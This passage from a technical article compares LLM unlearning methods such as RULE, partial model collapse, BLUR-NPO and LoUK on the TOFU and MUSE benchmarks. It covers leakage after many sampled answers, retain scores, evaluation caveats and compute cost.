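Now suppose that each round draws two answers and that the preference model always selects a harmless one if there is one. The selected answer contains the secret only when both answers do, so a probability of q becomes q². Starting from 40%, the probability falls to 16%, then 2.6%, then 0.07%, which gives an 8% chance of a leak in 128 answers. Real training is much less tidy, because the preference model has no access to the secret and can steer training away from it only indirectly, for example by favouring refusals.

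Partial model collapse therefore has much the same aim as the entropy penalty, but it uses a preference model to influence which answer becomes most likely, whereas the penalty reinforces whichever answer is already most likely.

### Leakage after 128 answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues compared both methods on TOFU at T = 1.0 and p = 1.0, along with two others that don't train on sampled answers. BLUR-NPO uses NPO's forget loss but sets priorities between forgetting and retaining instead of adding the two losses. LoUK aims to unlearn while training few weights. The retain score is the average entailment score over 200 sampled answers to each retain-set question, so higher is better.

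| | leak@1 | leak@16 | leak@128 | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 | 0.377 |
| Partial model collapse | 0.010 | 0.070 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

NPO and NPO+ENT had leak@128 scores of 0.745 and 0.764, so every method in the table did better than the entropy penalty. LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO when one answer is sampled but more often when 128 are, so testing only one answer per question can be misleading.

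Partial model collapse leaks very little, but its retain score is 36% below the original model's 0.369. Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute the drop to training only on the forget set. These results come from one outside test, and different settings might give a better balance between leakage and retention. Even so, the low leakage suggests that the penalty's inventors were right to move to sampled answers.

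RULE's leak@128 of 0.041 corresponds to about 16 of the 400 questions, and its retain score is slightly higher than the original model's. This is by far the best result in the comparison, but RULE will probably do less well in practice, because the entailment model that selects its training data also measures the result. If that model misses a kind of leak, perhaps a correct but incomplete answer, RULE won't train against that leak and the test won't count it. The retain score has a similar problem, because the scorer that measures it also picks the retain-set answers that RULE reinforces. Evaluating RULE with a different judge would be fairer.

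The extra training could also account for part of the improvement. RULE adds 15 epochs, and the comparison doesn't include a gradient difference model trained for 15 more epochs on the original forget set, so it is hard to tell how much the sampled leaks contribute.

A score far below the retrained model's 0.622 also means that RULE has removed more than memorised facts. The retrained model gets many answers right by luck, and RULE trains against correct answers whatever their source. This could reveal the answer RULE is meant to remove. For example, if an author writes in one of ten genres and the model names nine of them over 128 answers but never the tenth, the tenth is almost certainly the author's genre. The published examples don't include any of RULE's answers to forget-set questions, so it isn't clear whether the model behaves like this or avoids the subject.

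### A weaker result on news, and the cost

RULE did much worse on MUSE. Reisizadeh and colleagues started from a BLUR-NPO model and continued with NPO's loss, sampling 50 answers to each question and adding those with a ROUGE-L of at least 0.5. At T = 1.0 and p = 1.0, leak@128 on the news articles fell only from 0.79 to 0.68, and the retain score fell from 0.24 to 0.20. Leak@1 rose from 0.12 to 0.15, so RULE slowed the growth of leakage with k but did not reduce leakage when only one answer was sampled.

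One likely reason is that on TOFU, RULE trains on the same questions that the test uses. MUSE instead supplies raw articles, so Reisizadeh and colleagues had GPT-4o write the training questions and checked that none overlapped with the test. RULE therefore had to suppress facts that its training questions may not have covered. Developers usually can't predict what users will ask, so the MUSE result probably better reflects real use, although some of the 0.68 must again come from lucky guesses.

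RULE also takes much longer than ordinary unlearning. On TOFU, the whole process takes about two hours, more than half of it spent generating answers, while the initial unlearning alone takes 10 minutes. Two hours is very little time for a model with a billion weights and 400 questions, but generation takes longer with a larger model, more questions or more answers to each question. Catching rarer leaks would require more answers in every round.
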